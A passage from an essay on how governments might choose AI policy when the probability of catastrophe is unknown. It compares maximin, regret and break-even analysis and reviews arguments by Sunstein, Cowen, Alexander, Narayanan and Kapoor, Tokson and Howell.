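| Restrict | +4 | −100 | −1000 |

Both policies now have a worst outcome of −1000, so maximin ranks them equally. A common way to break such ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes, and proceeding wins because its second-worst outcome is +10, against −100 for restricting. Minimax regret now selects proceeding too, because its maximum regret is 900, against 1010 for restricting. Under α-maxmin the worst outcomes cancel, so proceeding wins whenever α is below 1, because it has the better best outcome.

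Adding one story about a pandemic has changed every recommendation, and it would have done so however far-fetched the story was. Officials could reply that such a pandemic is much less likely than dangerous AI. That may be true, but it is a judgment of likelihood. If q is the probability of the pandemic, restriction has the higher expected value when

906p > 6 + 1004q.

If the probability of dangerous AI is 5% and that of the pandemic is 1%, the government should restrict. If the two are equally likely, it should proceed, whatever that shared probability is. So officials may not need a precise number for either danger, but they need to know whether one is clearly more likely than the other.

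*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) calls the precautionary principle "practically indeterminate" for extreme risks. The principle usually means acting aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability, and in this example it supports both policies. Many people who oppose restrictions on AI claim that restrictions could end in catastrophe, so supporters of maximin can't ignore that possibility just to get an answer.

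### Rawls's conditions and Sunstein's defense

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, but he regarded it as an unusual rule that makes sense only in special circumstances. He thought it most persuasive when three conditions hold together:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
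- The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy. He imagined a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, many people might take the first option. Without any idea of the odds, he thought, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. He concluded that governments should take precautions when all three of Rawls's conditions hold, and he thought they probably held for climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein remarks that the crops now look badly dated as an example, as does nuclear power, for which Jon Elster once recommended maximin.

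Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin against four objections, which he takes from weakest to strongest. The first is that the argument is trivial, since people should obviously pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein replies that real policies seldom cost so little. But this is a large concession, because it means that Rawls's condition that people care little about gains rarely holds. Sunstein himself says that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

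Economists objected in the 1970s that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person might have to reject an option with a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, and choose one that is certain to turn out badly. Sunstein answers that this example includes probabilities, which nobody has under Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that the objection can succeed when people know the range of probabilities. If officials know that the chance of dangerous AI is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still favors restriction in the original two-state example, although proceeding has the higher expected value throughout that range.

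Friedman and Savage's followers deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that a revealed probability may have no basis. He thinks most people could say almost nothing about the chance that at least 100 million humans will be alive in 10,000 years, except that it is above 0% and below 100%.

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range, such as 1% to 5%. He mostly agrees, but says that such cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. When regulators can give a range, they may not need maximin. A range of 1% to 5% is entirely above the break-even point in the two-state example, so restriction has the higher expected value throughout that range.

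Sunstein says that a government considering maximin should look at how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and at what the government would lose by avoiding it. If one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 and −6, maximin favors the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the five extra points in the best case matter a great deal. He would not ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year just because it might lose $10 million.

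He also warns that a society that follows maximin for each of 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on one of them. It would then have nothing left for dangers that are less severe but still very bad, and that have a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may take too many precautions, since they will at least sleep better, but this is in tension with his warning about costs. He admits that the hardest cases call for judgment and that no simple rule covers them, so a government can use his conclusion to justify strong measures but not to decide how strong they should be. Mandatory safety tests and a worldwide ban could both count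 as strong measures, though their costs would differ enormously if AI is safe.

### When is a threat "realistic"?

Gardiner added a requirement that maximin be applied only to "realistic" outcomes, so that only credible threats count. Without some such requirement, a government would have to guard against any disaster that someone could describe. But deciding that a threat is credible seems much like deciding that it is probable enough to count.

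Suppose officials count a threat as realistic if its probability is above some minimum. If the minimum is one in a million, maximin favors restriction in the two-state example even at a probability of one in 100,000, which is hundreds of times lower than the break-even point of 0.66%. If officials raise the minimum to 0.66%, maximin gives the same answers as break-even analysis. Either way, they have to judge whether the threat's probability is above the minimum.

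A threat could instead count as realistic if people understand how it could come about and no evidence rules it out. This test avoids numbers, and AI catastrophe would pass it. But so would a pandemic that AI could stop and many other disasters, including some that restrictions on AI might cause, because the test would exclude little besides magic.

So Gardiner's requirement still involves a judgment of probability, though a weaker one than a p(doom). Officials only have to judge whether the danger is above or below a threshold, and Demis Hassabis's "non-negligible" would be enough. People can make this judgment even if they say no particular number is warranted, but not if they claim to know nothing at all about the probability. In that case, they have no way to tell which worst cases maximin should apply to.

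Another problem with a sharp line is that a danger just below it is ignored, while one just above it can justify almost any expense. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, and proposes telling agencies not to ignore a risk only because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. Expected value calculations gradually give a danger less weight as it becomes less likely, which maximin does not do.

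### Testing policies against thousands of futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed robust decision making, a method that puts less weight on choosing the right rule and more on improving the options. As Farber describes it, analysts run computer models of each policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions about the future. They look for policies that do acceptably well in many of these futures, and for the conditions under which each policy fails. Then they redesign the policies to cope with those conditions and run the models again.

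For the invented government, analysts might design a policy of proceeding with a tested ability to halt. Suppose it yields +8 if AI is safe and −150 if it is dangerous. If officials want at least +7 in the first case and no worse than −200 in the second, only this policy qualifies. Further runs might show that it fails when the danger appears too suddenly to halt in time, or when rivals abroad keep going. The analysts could then add earlier tests or an agreement between countries, and try again.

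The search for better options is the most useful part of the method, and it doesn't require a probability of catastrophe. But a policy that does well in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures doesn't have a 90% chance of doing well, because the analysts chose the futures. If they added another 1,000 in which AI becomes dangerous overnight, the proportion would fall even though nobody had learned anything new. A government that prefers whatever succeeds in most of the simulated futures is treating them as equally likely. This is the principle of insufficient reason, which Sunstein rejects as arbitrary.

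The method also needs models of how policies work. Climate scientists have them, and Farber describes how they combine climate models with shared scenarios of economic development and emissions. Nobody has comparable models linking, say, a licensing rule for AI companies to the chance of losing control of AI. Until someone does, robust decision making about AI will be more like a disciplined discussion of scenarios than a calculation.

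### What American agencies have to do

American agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 when they analyze the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. The 2003 version covers unquantifiable uncertainty in a few sentences. If scientific uncertainty is too great for probabilities, an agency can present several plausible scenarios, with any information about which is most likely, and should consider doing more research first. Farber complained in 2022 that the circular didn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. He proposed that agencies learn about methods such as α-maxmin and robust decision making, and explain which they used and why.

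His complaint applies again today. The office replaced the circular in November 2023, and according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. President Donald Trump ordered the office to revoke it that month, and it did so in February. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, confirms that the 2003 version is back in use. He thinks it is still useful but could have been better.

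The 2003 version also suggests that an agency short of data might defer a decision until it has more, while warning that delay has costs. In principle the agency should compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but Sunstein points out that it probably can't, because it lacks the information it would be waiting for.

Phillips-Robins thinks agencies should still quantify costs and benefits, even for extreme risks. The argument, which follows Friedman, is that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking because policymakers cannot avoid deciding. Phillips-Robins thinks agencies should also give reasons in words, because a calculation that multiplies a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss is too fragile to rely on alone.

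As with other arguments that infer a probability from a choice, the number that a decision implies gives the agency no evidence to show a skeptic or a court. Phillips-Robins makes the better practical argument that cost-benefit analysis is deeply entrenched in American government. A catastrophe that an agency leaves out of the calculation is likely to count as zero. An agency that can't defend an estimate could instead publish the break-even probability and explain why it thinks the probability of catastrophe is higher or lower.

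The circular applies only to formal agency regulations. Congress could restrict AI by law, and a president could negotiate a halt with other countries, without following it.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that ignorance about AI is a reason to go ahead with it. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring when it first appeared. It made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together, so people who keep arguing tend to become more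 pessimistic.

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but he argues that this would be no reason to relax.

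Alexander tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument. One is to say that disasters have rarely threatened humanity, so we should assume the chance of extinction is low unless someone gives strong evidence otherwise. But the answer depends on the reference class. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which would put the chance at about 0%. Alexander says that one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the newcomer replaced its predecessor every time, which would put the chance at about 100%.

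Another repair is to give extinction a 1% chance because it is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander answers that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and that anyone could lower the estimated chance of being killed by inventing additional harmless possibilities. The last repair is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger exists. He compares this to early statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, made before anyone had done the studies.

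These are good replies to the claim that ignorance makes extinction unlikely. At the time, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. But Alexander doesn't address the other half of Cowen's case. Cowen expects to be asked whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't possible. Americans have spent most of their lives protected by their country's power and by slow technological change, and he thinks this stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI. If the United States holds back, it may face the same upheaval without the benefits, while China develops the technology. AI may also help against other existential risks.

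In terms of the invented example, Cowen is disputing the scores for restriction. He thinks restriction offers no safe +4 and could also lead to some of the worst outcomes. That is a serious argument, but it depends on predictions. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, doesn't see international cooperation as an option, and thinks doing nothing could well bring no benefit. If nobody can foresee the results of radical technological change, nobody can make these predictions either. An agnostic who applied the principle evenly would have no more reason to go ahead than to wait. Cowen does support work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it.

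### Who has to justify what?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a conclusion close to Cowen's from a political principle. They hold that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, so the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. They therefore examine reasons why forecasts of extinction might be too high and set aside reasons why they might be too low. They say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictive policies.

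A burden of proof lets a government choose without a probability, because it tells the government to keep to a default until someone makes a good enough case against it. The rule is only as good as the default chosen. Regulators of medicines generally put the burden on the company, which has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the regulator because they value freedom. That is a respectable reason, but people who might die in a catastrophe could also say that companies owe them a justification for exposing them to that risk.

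They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Governments should instead adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should become quicker to respond to new evidence. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

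Both requirements are sensible, but the invented example shows their limits. Suppose better computer security at AI companies would prevent enough ordinary crime to cover its cost. It yields +11 if AI is safe and −900 if AI is dangerous, and both results are better than those of simply proceeding. A government can adopt it without any view about p(doom), but it still has to decide whether to go further. Full restriction yields +4 and −100, which is seven points worse than better security if AI is safe and 800 points better if AI is dangerous. The break-even probability is now 7/807, or about 0.87%. Policies that help in every case are worth having, but a government that adopts them still faces nearly the same question about whether to restrict AI.

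The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (September 2024), as part of a general case for precaution. He says that if governments could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, much of existing law would be invalid. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. For a technology that creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. He considered a California bill requiring basic safety measures from developers of the most advanced models a small step in the right direction.

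Tokson is right that governments need not wait for exact figures, but his case depends on the risk being nontrivial rather than on maximin. To show that the risk is nontrivial, he relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If that figure is even roughly right, restriction has the higher expected value in the two-state example, so maximin isn't needed. If it isn't, Tokson needs another way to show that the threat is realistic. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevents are likely to outweigh the harms, a comparison that maximin excludes. He doesn't consider that regulation might itself lead to catastrophe, and if it might, maximin doesn't favor either policy.

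Bronwyn Howell uses uncertainty to argue against general rules in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. European and American regulators have relied on risk management, in which developers identify possible harms in advance and reduce them. Howell thinks this suits older software, which engineers designed to behave precisely, but not generative AI, which keeps adapting and interacts with societies that nobody fully understands. Because rules can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and some harm is inevitable while people learn, Howell would have governments write rules for particular uses and arrange redress for victims. Howell considers insurance a more constructive approach than general risk management.

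Tokson and Howell both start from the fact that nobody can predict what AI will do. They differ mainly in the harms they have in mind. Howell's proposal works well for a harmful medical chatbot. The victims can claim compensation, the insurer can raise the developer's premium, and regulators can write a better rule for medical uses. None of this works after extinction, because nobody is left to make a claim or learn from the mistake. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would probably bankrupt the insurers. For harms on that scale, compensation can't replace prevention, even though a government that acts beforehand will have only weak evidence.
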